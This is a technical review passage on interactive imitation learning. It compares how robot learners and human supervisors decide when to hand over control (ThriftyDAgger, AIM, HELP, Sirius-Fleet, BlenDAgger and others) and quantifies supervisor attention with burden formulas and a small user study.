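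LazyDAgger still triggers interventions based on disagreement between the learner and the expert, which is an imperfect measure of risk. The learner can safely take a very different path from the expert's while the arm carries the ring through open air, but a small difference at the cylinder can wedge the ring. LazyDAgger's thresholds also had to be tuned by hand, and each new value required another run of the experiment, which meant more work for the supervisor.

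ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, replaces disagreement with two other reasons to ask for help and sets its thresholds automatically. One reason is novelty, meaning that the state is unlike those in the expert's data. The system measures novelty much as HG-DAgger measures doubt, from how much the outputs of an ensemble vary. Its ensemble has five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The formula differs only in taking the plain average of the variances, so variances of 0.03 and 0.04, which gave a doubt of 0.05, give a novelty of 0.035.

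Novelty isn't enough, because a state can be familiar and still hard. Every successful demonstration of the ring task includes the moment when the ring meets the cylinder, so the networks may well agree there, yet that is where attempts tend to fail. The other reason to ask is therefore risk:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the chance that the learner will complete the task if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues alone, with a slight discount for delay. Unlike the $Q$ in Expert Intervention Learning, this $Q$ predicts an outcome. Its training target is 1 in a state where the ring is already on the cylinder. In any other state, the target is $\gamma\,Q(s', a')$, where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the learner's action there, and $\gamma$ is 0.9999. Repeated training propagates the value of success backwards from the goal. A state from which the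 learner is certain to finish in 100 steps should end up with a $Q$ of $0.9999^{100}$, or about 0.99, and a risk of 0.01. A state in which the ring is permanently stuck should end up with a risk close to 1.

The estimate requires a system that can recognise success. To train $Q$ on the ring task, Hoque and colleagues also had the learner make ten attempts without help every 2,000 steps. These attempts take almost no effort in a simulator, but on a real robot somebody has to clean up after the failures.

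While the learner acts, the robot asks for help if

$$\text{Novelty}(s_t) > \delta_{\text{ask}} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s_t, a^L_t) > \beta_{\text{ask}}$$

and while the expert acts, the system hands control back if

$$\lVert a^L_t - a^E_t \rVert^2 < \delta_{\text{back}} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Risk}(s_t, a^L_t) < \beta_{\text{back}}$$

where $a^L_t$ is the action the learner proposes and $a^E_t$ is the expert's action. As in LazyDAgger, the standard for handback is stricter, with $\beta_{\text{back}}$ below $\beta_{\text{ask}}$.

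The request rule uses "or" and the handback rule uses "and" because the risk estimate is reliable only in states similar to those it was trained on. In an unfamiliar state the estimate may be too low, so novelty alone must be enough to trigger a request. Handback requires both a low risk estimate and a match between the learner's action and the expert's, because the match suggests that the robot is back in familiar states.

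### From a target rate to thresholds

ThriftyDAgger's user sets one number, the share of steps at which the robot should ask for help. The system computes novelty and risk for every state the learner has visited so far. If the chosen share is 1 percent, it sets the asking threshold for each measure at the 99th percentile, so out of 5,000 visited states, 50 would exceed the novelty threshold and 50 the risk threshold. For handback, $\beta_{\text{back}}$ is the median risk over the same states, so a takeover continues until the estimated risk is lower than in half of them. The other handback threshold, $\delta_{\text{back}}$, is the average squared difference between the learner's and the expert's actions in the states where the expert acted. After every attempt, the system recomputes the thresholds, then updates the learner on the expert's steps and the risk estimate on both the expert's and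 the learner's steps.

Since either signal can trigger a request, a target of 1 percent for each allows up to 2 percent in total. On the ring task, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15 percent for novelty and 0.79 percent for risk.

The target also limits only how often the robot requests help, not how long the expert stays in control. Over 10,000 training steps on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests, and the expert was in control for 4,153 steps, or about 49 per takeover. LazyDAgger made 82 requests, with takeovers of about 12 steps, and SafeDAgger made 334, with takeovers of about 5. If the takeovers are too long, the designer can set $\beta_{\text{back}}$ to a higher percentile than the median.

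A more basic problem with percentiles is that they aren't tied to a particular level of danger. HG-DAgger derives its threshold from the moments when a person stepped in, whereas ThriftyDAgger's depends on how often the person is willing to be called. The worst 1 percent of states may leave out many in which a weak learner needs help, or include some that a strong learner would have handled. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the target rate, for instance by lowering it at night when fewer operators are available. This suits the operators, but the robots need just as much help at night.

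### Signals in newer gates

Ensemble variance is misleading when a task has more than one good solution. If some demonstrations go clockwise around an obstacle and others anticlockwise, the networks may split between the two routes even though each has learned a good one. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) avoids this by using a single diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its gate adds noise to the policy's proposed action and measures how well the policy can remove it, which is the same error that training minimises. The robot calls for help if the error stays above a high percentile of the training errors, usually the 99th, for one or two readings in a row. *AutoIntervene* compares the camera views and planned movements with a memory of successful recordings, because two moments in a task can look alike but require different actions.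 *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy with five components, one for each phase of a pushing task, and its gate monitors how the policy divides its weight among them. Some sharing is normal between phases, so the gate ignores it for up to a second and a half. The robot calls for help if the transition takes longer, if the policy keeps mixing phases that don't follow each other, or if it keeps returning to an earlier phase. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold after each takeover according to whether the call seems to have come too early or too late.

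### While the robot waits

The designer also has to decide what the robot does while it waits for the supervisor. The simplest option is to stop. Heo and colleagues' robot holds its position, and the ring simulation in ThriftyDAgger freezes until the supervisor presses a key, which also keeps idle moments out of the training data. A real robot can hold its joints still, but objects around it can keep moving, such as a ring slipping out of its gripper.

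If stopping isn't safe, the robot has to request help earlier. Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict disagreement one second ahead and saw a similar trend. One second may be enough for a driver whose hands are near the wheel, but it is too short for someone in another room.

In *AutoIntervene*, the operator steers with a pair of leader arms, which receive the same commands as the robot's arms while the learner is in control. The leader arms are therefore already in the right pose when a takeover begins, and the operator can start correcting without aligning them first.

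### Sharing supervisors among several robots

With more than one robot, requests can overlap. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, where each participant looked after three simulated robots, requests joined a first-in, first-out queue. A chime signaled the participant to leave a card game and help each waiting robot in turn. This kind of queue is easy to build and understand, but it ignores urgency, so a robot that has safely paused may get help before one that is about to drop something.

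*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks the robots by a priority score computed at every time step. A free supervisor goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. She stays for a minimum time, five steps in the simulations, so that small changes in the ranking don't send her back and forth. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

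The recommended ranking starts with robots that have already failed, because they can do nothing until a person resets them. Robots whose learner is most uncertain come next, followed by those most likely to fail soon. Early in training, the system leaves failed robots where they are. A robot with a weak learner is likely to fail again after a reset, and resets produce no demonstrations, so the supervisors' time is better spent on takeovers.

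In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this ranking led to more completed tasks than the alternatives in all three environments. It did not always reduce failures. When the task was to turn a cube in a robot hand, it led to more resets than the other rankings, perhaps because prompt resets gave a struggling learner more chances to drop the cube. The supervisors were trained programs that moved between robots instantly, so the results don't account for the burden of switching that LazyDAgger was designed to reduce.

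In the ThriftyDAgger study, a robot waiting for a supervisor stands still, whereas in Fleet-DAgger it keeps following the learner's policy unless it has already failed. A robot that keeps moving may recover by itself, but it may also turn a state that needed a small correction into one that needs a reset. Standing still wastes robot time but preserves the state the learner needed help with, so it is usually the better choice when the aim is to collect corrections and the task allows a pause.

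### When nobody answers

No ranking of requests helps if they arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose ten robots each request help once every ten minutes, and each takeover occupies the supervisor for two minutes. The robots then create 20 minutes of work every ten minutes, so the queue grows for as long as they keep requesting help.

The methods above mostly assume that an expert will eventually respond to a request for help. Lee and colleagues also have the expert take over if the robot has neither finished nor asked for help after 250 to 600 steps, depending on the task. This time limit catches cases that the gating signal misses. In one attempt to plug in a charger, an ensemble gate did not request help even though the robot was making no progress, and the expert took over only when the time limit was reached, after 25 seconds. But the limit still relies on an expert being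 available.

If a supervisor might not respond in time, the designer has to decide how long the robot should wait, whom the system calls next, and what the robot does if nobody responds. An arm holding a ring can put it down and end the attempt, but a robot carrying something hot or heavy needs a fallback worked out in advance. The system should also record that the request went unanswered. If the attempt then fails, it is a missed failure even though the signal worked, and the remedy is to add supervisors or run fewer robots rather than make the gate more sensitive.

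## Combining human and robot gating

Human and robot gating both fail when a problem goes undetected, but people and warning signals don't miss quite the same problems. Several groups have therefore combined the two methods. Their hybrid schemes differ mainly in which decisions a person still makes.

| How the two are joined | Who starts a takeover | Who supplies the correction | Who still watches |
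|---|---|---|---|
| The person gates first, then a learned gate replaces her | The person for one or two runs, then the gate | The person | Nobody after the first runs |
| Either one can call | A person on the floor or a predictor | A second person, by remote control | The person on the floor |
| A learned monitor asks a person to look | The person, once the monitor has called her | The person | A person in the first round, later only on request |
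| A program handles most of the trouble | The program, or a person for safety | Mostly the program | Somebody, for safety |
| Person and learner share control | The person | Both at once | The person, throughout |

Several of these schemes train a gate on what people did during takeovers. HG-DAgger's uncertainty threshold was an early version. Takeovers are useful training data because they show where the learner needed help, and the system records them anyway. But a gate trained on one person's takeovers may overlook whatever that person overlooked. Wan and colleagues, who surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, add that how much is lost by replacing human judgement with a learned model depends on how far the model's training data differs from the situations where it will be used.

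### Learning the gate from one or two supervised runs

Cai and colleagues call their method AIM, short for Adaptive Intervention Mechanism. It begins as human gating and soon becomes robot gating.

1. The expert watches the learner for one or two runs and takes over when she sees fit. The system stores her steps and the learner's steps separately.
2. The system trains a function $Q^I(s,a)$ that scores how likely the expert would be to step in if the learner took action $a$ in state $s$.
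3. It sets a threshold on that score, and the expert stops watching.
4. From then on, the robot calls the expert whenever the score of its proposed action exceeds the threshold. She keeps control until the learner's proposed actions are close to hers.
5. The system keeps training the learner on the expert's steps, and it updates the function and the threshold as new data come in.

The labels for step 2 come from states in which the expert acted. Her action gets the label −1. The system then computes the action the current learner would take in the same state and labels it +1 if its squared distance from the expert's action exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. Otherwise, the learner's action gets no label.

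In the driving simulator that Cai and colleagues used, an action is two numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration. The example below uses invented actions and a limit of 0.05.

| Action | Steering, acceleration | Squared distance from the expert's action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | −0.30, 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| Learner's, early in training | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.17 | +1 |
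| Learner's, later in training | −0.20, 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 | None |

Training penalises the squared gap between score and label. If the function scores the expert's action −0.6 (label −1) and the learner's early action 0.2 (label +1), the penalties are 0.16 and 0.64. The later action adds no penalty. As the learner becomes more like the expert, the +1 labels disappear, and the scores of its actions fall towards the expert's −1.

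The limit $\epsilon$ is the average squared distance between the expert's and the learner's actions over all the expert's steps. ThriftyDAgger uses the same average for handback, and AIM uses it for both handback and labelling. Actions therefore count as too different when they differ more than is usual for this learner, and the limit gets stricter as the learner improves.

These labels cover only states in which the expert acted. A second training term, called a temporal-difference loss, extends the scores to other states by penalising

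$$\left(Q^I(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q^I(s',a')\right)^2$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is any action available there and $\gamma$ is 0.99. There is no reward in this formula. It pulls the score of each step towards 99 percent of the highest score in the next state, so warnings spread backwards, as the value of success does in ThriftyDAgger. If some state has a score of 1, the target fifty steps earlier is about 0.61. The robot can then call before it reaches the state in which the expert had to step in. When Cai and colleagues removed this term, the learner's success rate in the driving simulator fell from 82 to 57 percent.

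The formula uses the highest score of any possible next action, even if the learner would choose a harmless one, so it is biased towards warning. This bias has less effect than it might because the threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for the learner's own stored steps, and so depends only on how the scores rank.

As in ThriftyDAgger, a fixed share of the stored steps exceeds the threshold, however good the learner becomes, but requests for help can still stop. On a simple test road, after 2,000 training steps, the robot requested help only near the traffic cones and a roadblock. After 3,000 steps it no longer did so at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it made no requests at all. Presumably the learner had by then stopped getting into the kind of situation that made up the top 5 percent of stored steps.

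AIM lets the expert stop watching almost immediately, so its gate depends heavily on what she did in the first one or two runs. A slow reaction does limited harm, because the labels compare actions rather than just copying her timing, and the temporal-difference term extends the warning to the moments before she took over. Bad habits do more harm, because if she always cuts a particular corner, the gate will flag a learner that takes the corner properly as being in trouble.

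A hazard is even harder to correct if the supervisor never took over for it, because it has no label of its own. Once she has stopped watching, it can get one only if the gate fires there and the robot requests her help.

The experiments could not reveal this problem, because the expert was a trained network whose monitoring never lapsed as a person's would. It took over whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a correct expert and ran no study with people, and warn developers about expert bias and overdependence on automation.

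### Letting a person or a predictor call

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a person watches throughout, and a predictor can also start a takeover. Two people supervise twelve robots that do laboratory chores, such as moving test tubes between racks or putting a beaker in a refrigerator. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them and resets their workspaces. A teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and handles only takeovers.

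The split reserves teleoperators' time for teleoperation, which is the scarcer skill. A teleoperator has to learn, for example, to slow down when inserting a test tube and to lift it high enough to clear the rack. Training someone to do this consistently can take weeks or months, so having that person walk around and tidy up after the robots would be wasteful.

Suppose a robot keeps missing the hole in the rack with a test tube. The takeover then runs as follows.

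1. At every control step, the robot sends its observations to a central server. There the policy, a vision-language-action model, computes the next actions, and the predictor computes whether the robot needs a takeover.
2. If the predictor's answer is yes, or if the floor operator presses a key on a portable keyboard, the robot discards its queued actions and waits.
3. The teleoperator gets a notification, and the system sends that robot's camera feed to the headset.
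4. Once commands from the headset reach the robot, the teleoperator inserts the tube and finishes the attempt. The policy doesn't get control back until the next one.
5. The floor operator resets the scene, often to an arrangement in which the policy tends to fail.

The predictor is a vision-language model with two billion parameters. Its positive training examples are observations from when the floor operator called for a takeover, and its negative examples come from normal autonomous operation.

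Zhai and colleagues do not report the predictor's accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the floor operator's calls it could replace. The accuracy figures in their paper are for VLAC-CUT, a separate model that sorts recordings after the fact. The floor operator kept watching during the experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform with the predictor alone.

The predictor can reproduce the floor operator's delays and oversights. Each positive example marks the moment of a keypress, so if the operator tends to press two seconds late, the predictor learns to call two seconds late. An operator watching twelve robots will also miss things. If a tube tips over at one robot while the operator is resetting another, nobody calls, and those images may end up among the negative examples unless someone filters out failed attempts. The predictor would then learn that a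 tipped tube is normal. Labelling a stretch of time before each keypress as positive, as Expert Intervention Learning does with the steps before a takeover, would help with the delay but not with the missed tube.

When one person watches twelve robots, the absence of a call is also weak evidence that the learner did well, so HELP does not treat it as approval. VLAC-CUT estimates how the task is progressing and divides each autonomous recording into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery. Only the progress and recovery stretches are used for training. If the whole recording were used, an attempt that succeeded after three fumbled grasps would teach the policy to repeat those fumbles.

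Zhai and colleagues compared this with training on the same number of human corrections alone. Adding the selected stretches raised the success rate in all seven comparisons. In the second round of the refrigerator task, for example, the success rate was 80 percent with them and 60 percent without. The extra data required no additional takeovers, but training VLAC-CUT required a large set of hand-annotated recordings.

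### Turning takeovers into a monitor for a fleet

Sirius and its successor, Sirius-Fleet, show how a human-gated system can produce the training data for a robot-gated one. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, designed Sirius for robots that keep learning while they do useful work. An operator watches continuously and takes over when the robot makes a mistake or is about to. Liu and colleagues considered robot gating but rejected it because they wanted the work to succeed every time.

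While the robot works with its current policy, the system trains the next one. It sorts the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the robot's ordinary steps and the steps just before each takeover. It gives takeovers a high weight in training, as in Intervention Weighted Regression, and the steps just before them a low weight, since the operator evidently thought the robot was about to fail. A system that works for months also accumulates a lot of repetitive data. Liu and colleagues found that storing only 15 percent of the data gave a policy at least as good as storing all of it.

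Sirius-Fleet uses the same steps before takeovers to train a monitor. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds the monitor around a world model, a network trained on many robot videos to predict what the cameras will show next. The world model works with compressed images and generates several possible continuations of the current scene. Two detectors score these predictions, and the system averages each detector's scores.

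- A failure classifier estimates whether a scene looks like ordinary running, like the stretch before a takeover or like human control. Each task has its own classifier, which the system updates after every round with the latest takeovers.
- A novelty detector groups past scenes from the task into clusters and measures how far a new scene lies from the nearest cluster centre.

When the monitor predicts trouble, it alerts a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take over. A false alarm therefore only requires the person to check the robot, whereas in ThriftyDAgger it puts the expert in control.

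The novelty threshold depends on how well the robot is doing at each task. It is a percentile of the distances in held-out data, which Liu and colleagues fitted with a curve:

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2x}$$

Here $x$ is the share of steps that the robot handled alone. If people did all the work, the threshold is at about the 78th percentile. It rises to the 92nd when the robot does half the steps and to between the 94th and 95th when it does all of them. A struggling robot thus calls more readily than a competent one. (The formula in the paper has the human share in place of $x$, which would have the opposite effect. The paper's plot and description both fit the version given here.)

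Somebody has to watch every run in the first round, because there are no takeovers yet to train the classifier on. In the next two rounds, people watched only when the monitor alerted them. With their help, the robots succeeded in more than 95 percent of attempts, both on 12 simulated tasks and on 10 real ones. Only five operators took part, and the tasks were slow enough that a person could easily correct a mistake by remote control.

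The failure classifier learns only from failures that made an operator step in, so it has the same blind spots as the operators. The novelty detector does not need takeovers and can catch some of what the operators missed, but a failure that is both common and overlooked can escape both detectors. Suppose the robot often leaves a cupboard door slightly open, and nobody notices in the first round. The classifier gets no example of this failure, and the images of the open door join the clusters, so the novelty detector treats them as familiar. In later rounds, people watch only when the monitor alerts them, so they have little chance of adding the missing example. A separate check of finished tasks could reveal such failures.

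Liu and colleagues tested the detectors by having an operator supervise a set of runs in full, then comparing the states where she took over with the states the detectors flagged. The two detectors together matched her takeovers better than either one alone. This test is useful for measuring unneeded requests and late warnings, but it can't reveal kinds of failure that both she and the detectors miss. If a detector caught a failure she had overlooked, the comparison would count it as an error.

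*ARMADA* (2025) describes a later system that also detects failures automatically and shares human help among several robots. Over three evaluation rounds, its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of the difference comes from *ARMADA*'s higher starting rate, since its method of rewinding the robot required more intervention in the first round. A falling rate is also harder to interpret when a monitor triggers the interventions, because the policy may have improved or the monitor may have become worse at detecting failures.

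### Training the gate on results

A gate can learn from whether help led to progress instead of from when people stepped in. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a request policy this way in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* because, they point out, even experts sometimes intervene at the wrong time. Their robot explores tunnels and other rough terrain, and a person helps by marking a point on a map for it to drive to. The navigation program doesn't learn from this help, so the system is not interactive imitation learning, but a learner's gate could use the same approach.

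The request policy was trained by reinforcement learning on 134 recorded missions in simulation. At each step, the policy earns a point if the robot covers new ground and loses one if it doesn't. A request that brings useful help earns between 6 and 11 points, depending on how much new ground the robot then covers. If the help achieves nothing, the policy loses a point. If nobody responds, it loses a point when the robot gets going again by itself and gains one when the robot stays stuck.

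Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in ten-minute sessions while also checking labels on images. The robot made an average of 10.7 requests per session with the learned policy and 17.0 with fixed rules, such as asking for help when it has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. With the learned policy, the robot also explored more ground, 678 square metres compared with 596, and participants reported a lower workload.

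A gate scored by results need not copy a person's bad timing, but it does not account for anything the score leaves out. Jiang and colleagues measured progress by explored area, so a robot that scraped along a wall while covering new ground would appear to be making good progress. For a robot arm, the measure would need to include damage as well as task completion. The missions were also recorded with human help, so they provide little data on situations in which nobody ever intervened.

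### Letting a program make the correction

The trained program that intervenes in *UniIntervene++* learns from results too. This program, called the scheduler, has three options:

- It can leave control with the learner.
- It can start a trajectory correction, which steers the gripper back to a reachable point on the path of a successful demonstration.
- It can start a task program called CodePolicy, which combines ready-made movements, grips and pauses according to where the objects seem to be.

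The chosen option runs until it finishes or runs out of time, and then the scheduler chooses again. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without catching it. The task program opened the gripper, lined it up again and grasped the ring. An older automatic method, which could only guide the arm back to the demonstrated path, completed the rest of the movement with an empty gripper.

The scheduler learns how much each option is worth from the task reward, minus a charge for using either form of assistance and a charge for taking a long time. Suppose success is worth 1 and assistance costs 0.1. If the learner would succeed from the current state 60 percent of the time and the task program 80 percent, the program is worth 0.7 and gets control. Once the learner would succeed 75 percent of the time, it is worth more than the program and keeps control. (These numbers are invented and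 ignore the charge for time.)

If the task program did better early on, the scheduler might keep choosing it, and the learner could never get the chance to show it has improved. The system therefore sets aside regular periods in which the learner must act without assistance. The learner passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row make the next period longer, and straying makes it shorter. During training on the ring task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 percent.

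Across five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 0.77 percent of training steps, compared with 54.03 percent in HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator makes the corrections. Human and automatic interventions together took up 56.04 percent of steps, so the learner got about as much help as in HIL-SERL, but nearly all of it came from programs. On the two tasks where the developers removed the task program, the learner never succeeded. That program has to contain a good deal of knowledge about the task, and the 0.77 percent does not include the time needed to prepare it.

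The low rate of human control doesn't show that the robot can train unattended. Somebody still has to be watching when an unsafe movement begins to stop it in time, especially early in training, when most of the human takeovers occurred.

Since the scheduler learns from rewards and penalties, it doesn't copy the operator's habits about when to step in. But it can miss problems that the task reward and the demonstration don't capture. If the reward depends only on whether the ring arrives, the scheduler isn't trained to prevent scratches along the way. The test in the unassisted periods has a similar weakness, because a learner that finds a good route far from the demonstrated one fails unless it completes the task.

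### Sharing control during a takeover

In all the schemes above, one party controls the robot at a time. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, combine the two parties' actions instead:

$$a_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,a^E_t + \alpha_t\,a^L_t$$

Here $a^E_t$ is the person's action, $a^L_t$ is the learner's, and $\alpha_t$ is the learner's share of control, between 0 and 1. This blend lasts until the person stops correcting, whereas Zhu and colleagues' two-second blend only smooths the start of a takeover.

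It removes the switch within a takeover, but the person still watches the robot and decides when to step in, as in HG-DAgger.

Once she moves the controls, three quantities determine the learner's share. $S$ measures how similar the directions of the two actions are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. $C$ is the learner's confidence, which is high when the current observation resembles its training data. $M$ is the size of the person's input, from 0 to 1. The share is

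$$\alpha = f(S,M)\,f(C,M), \qquad f(w,M) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(w-M-0.5)}}$$

The function $f$ is close to 1 when $w$ is well above $M + 0.5$ and close to 0 when $w$ is well below it. The table shows the result for four invented inputs.

| What the person does | $S$ | $C$ | $M$ | Learner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudges in the learner's direction | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Pushes harder in the same direction | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
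| Nudges in the opposite direction | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Less than 0.01 |
| Nudges in the learner's direction, in an unfamiliar state | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The system computes a separate share of control for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so the person can correct the gripper's height while the learner keeps steering it sideways. It averages each new share with the previous one to avoid sudden changes. During corrections, the person and the learner had about equal control. In a simulated coffee-making task, the robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger.

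The learner then imitates the blended action, which is partly its own. In the coffee task, this worked better than training on the person's part alone, although it seems risky and the 96-robot system described earlier discards training chunks that mix human and learner actions. The blend had the higher success rate in every round, ending at 27 percent against 23. HG-DAgger reached 5 percent and a fixed half-and-half mix reached 15, so blending seems to help even without the formula, possibly because blended corrections stay closer to movements the learner already knows.

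On real robots, with data from two of the paper's authors, the learner stowed a can in a cupboard in 70 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent for HG-DAgger, and scooped almonds into a bag in 50 percent, compared with 15 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Fourteen people with little robot experience also collected data faster with blending, but Smith and colleagues found no clear difference in how demanding the participants thought the work was.

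Blending has no learned gate that could inherit the person's blind spots, but it also has nothing to alert her if she doesn't notice a failure. It adds another weakness when the learner is confident but wrong. Suppose the gripper is heading for a point just beside a cupboard handle, in a scene that resembles the training data. The person nudges it towards the handle, which is almost the direction it was already moving. Under the formula, this counts as agreement, so the learner keeps most of the control. The robot may still miss, and the recorded action is mostly the learner's mistake. She can override the learner by pushing harder, provided she realises in time that her first correction had little effect.

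## Counting the human attention each design takes

Supervising a learning robot can take a person's time in three ways. She may have to watch the robot while it acts (monitoring time), and she has to control it when she takes over (active control time). If she has other work, each takeover also takes switching time, because she must stop what she is doing, get to the robot, work out what went wrong and afterwards find her place in her own work. Human gating takes mostly monitoring time, which robot gating replaces, at least in principle, with switching time.

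### What the burden formula counts

In the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

Here $B$ is the expected burden of one attempt at the task, $C$ is the expected number of takeovers in that attempt, and $I$ is the expected number of steps the expert controls the robot in each takeover. $L$ is the switching time for one takeover, including both the switch to the robot and the switch back. $B$, $I$ and $L$ are measured in steps, where one step is the time one action takes.

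The earlier LazyDAgger paper gives the same sum in a different form, $B = LC + D$, where $C$ counts switches in both directions, $L$ is the burden of a single switch, measured in steps, and $D$ is the total number of expert steps. In an example from Hoque and colleagues, a supervisor who takes over ten times for two steps each has a burden of $20L + 20$ steps, compared with $4L + 20$ if she takes over twice for ten steps each. If a switch is equivalent to five steps, the totals are 120 and 40 steps for the same amount of demonstration.

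The formula works well for comparing robot-gated methods with each other, since none of them needs anyone to watch the robot. But it has no term for watching, which human gating requires. Hoque and colleagues describe constant monitoring as a serious burden but don't quantify it.

Leaving out monitoring time makes a large difference on the ring task. In successful training attempts under HG-DAgger, the expert took over 1.49 times on average and controlled the arm for 20.3 steps, so the burden is $20.3 + 1.49L$. Under ThriftyDAgger, the expert took over 0.88 times and controlled the arm for 43.6 steps, which gives $43.6 + 0.88L$. By this count, human gating is less of a burden unless $L$, the burden of each switch, exceeds 38 steps. But HG-DAgger's expert also watched the learner for 97.1 steps per attempt, which the formula doesn't count.

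A fuller count of attention adds the monitoring time $W$:

$$A = W + C\,(L + I)$$

### A break-even on the ring task

With monitoring included, the comparison reverses. Under HG-DAgger, $W$ is 97.1 steps and $L$ is close to zero because the expert is already watching, so an attempt takes about 117 steps of attention. Under ThriftyDAgger, $W$ is zero if she really does ignore the robot between calls, and an attempt takes $43.6 + 0.88L$. The two are equal when

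$$L = \frac{117.4 - 43.6}{0.88} \approx 84$$

ThriftyDAgger therefore saves attention unless switching takes more than about 84 steps' worth of attention per takeover. The table gives the same calculation for the other robot-gated methods. Its first three numeric columns are averages over successful training attempts.

| Method | Learner's steps | Expert's steps | Takeovers | Break-even switching cost | Break-even, counting failed attempts |
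|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 97.1 | 20.3 | 1.49 | | |
| SafeDAgger | 88.8 | 19.8 | 3.89 | 25 | 13 |
| LazyDAgger | 102.1 | 13.2 | 1.46 | 71 | 42 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 60.0 | 43.6 | 0.88 | 84 | 60 |

SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger need almost the same active control time. But SafeDAgger calls the expert about four times per attempt, so if each switch takes even a modest amount of attention, that cancels out what SafeDAgger saves on monitoring.

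Looking only at successful attempts favours the robot-gated methods, because it leaves out the attention that failed attempts take. All 83 training attempts succeeded with HG-DAgger, compared with 76 of 86 for ThriftyDAgger, 48 of 73 for SafeDAgger and 37 of 67 for LazyDAgger. The last column divides all the attention in the 10,000-step training run by the number of successes. This lowers the break-even points, though ThriftyDAgger's is still 60 steps.

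How long that is depends on the robot. In the user study described below, a step of the ring task took roughly one and a half to two seconds, so 84 steps would take two to three minutes and SafeDAgger's 25 steps would take 40 to 50 seconds. Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, with the expert's actions one second apart. Per successful attempt, HG-DAgger needed 69.4 steps of attention, while ThriftyDAgger needed 15.2 steps of control and 1.42 takeovers. The break-even is about 38 seconds, which is ample time for someone at the controls to take over but perhaps not for someone in another room.

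The calculation also assumes that free time is equally useful however it is divided. On the ring task, the learner worked alone for about 68 steps per call under ThriftyDAgger, but only about 23 under SafeDAgger. A supervisor could answer a short email in the longer gap, but she might well keep watching the robot during the shorter one, so that her attention goes to monitoring as well as switching.

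### Ten people, three robots and a card game

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues tested these methods on ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each participant supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task and used each of the four methods for 350 steps, in random order. With the robot-gated methods, participants spent the time between calls playing Concentration, a memory game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards. With HG-DAgger, they instead watched all three robots side by side and took over whenever they thought it would lead to more successes.

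| Method | Successes | Takeovers | Steps in control | Active control time | Session length | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | 533 s | 793 s | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 448 s | 613 s | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 415 s | 610 s | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 365 s | 626 s | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the three robots together completed the task 9.2 times per session on average, compared with 5.1 times with HG-DAgger. Participants spent 365 seconds controlling the robots and could play the card game for the rest of the session. HG-DAgger required their attention for the full 793 seconds, including 533 seconds controlling the robots.

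LazyDAgger had as many successes as HG-DAgger, but SafeDAgger did worse than both while interrupting people about twice as often, so the result doesn't show that robot gating is better in general. The quality of the gate seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a program controlled it.

After trying all four methods, participants rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 to 5, using questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more mentally demanding and more frustrating than LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. With HG-DAgger, participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once, even though they had nothing else to do. With SafeDAgger, they were frustrated because they made little progress in the card game and the robots kept requesting help in very similar states. Because participants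 gave the ratings at the end, the ratings depend on how well they remembered the earlier sessions.

Ten people is a small sample, and the study has other limits that affect the comparison with human gating in particular:

- The HG-DAgger sessions lasted longer because the computer had to draw all three robots at once. In a session of about 620 seconds, like the others, ThriftyDAgger would have saved about 40 percent of the participant's attention. The raw figures suggest 54 percent.
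- Without a card game under HG-DAgger, the study can't show how people would have divided their attention if they had tried to watch and work at the same time, as many supervisors probably would.
- The simulation paused until the person acted. A participant arriving from the card game could study the scene for as long as she liked, and nothing slipped or fell in the meantime. This probably helped the robot-gated methods more, since people who had been watching already knew what had happened.

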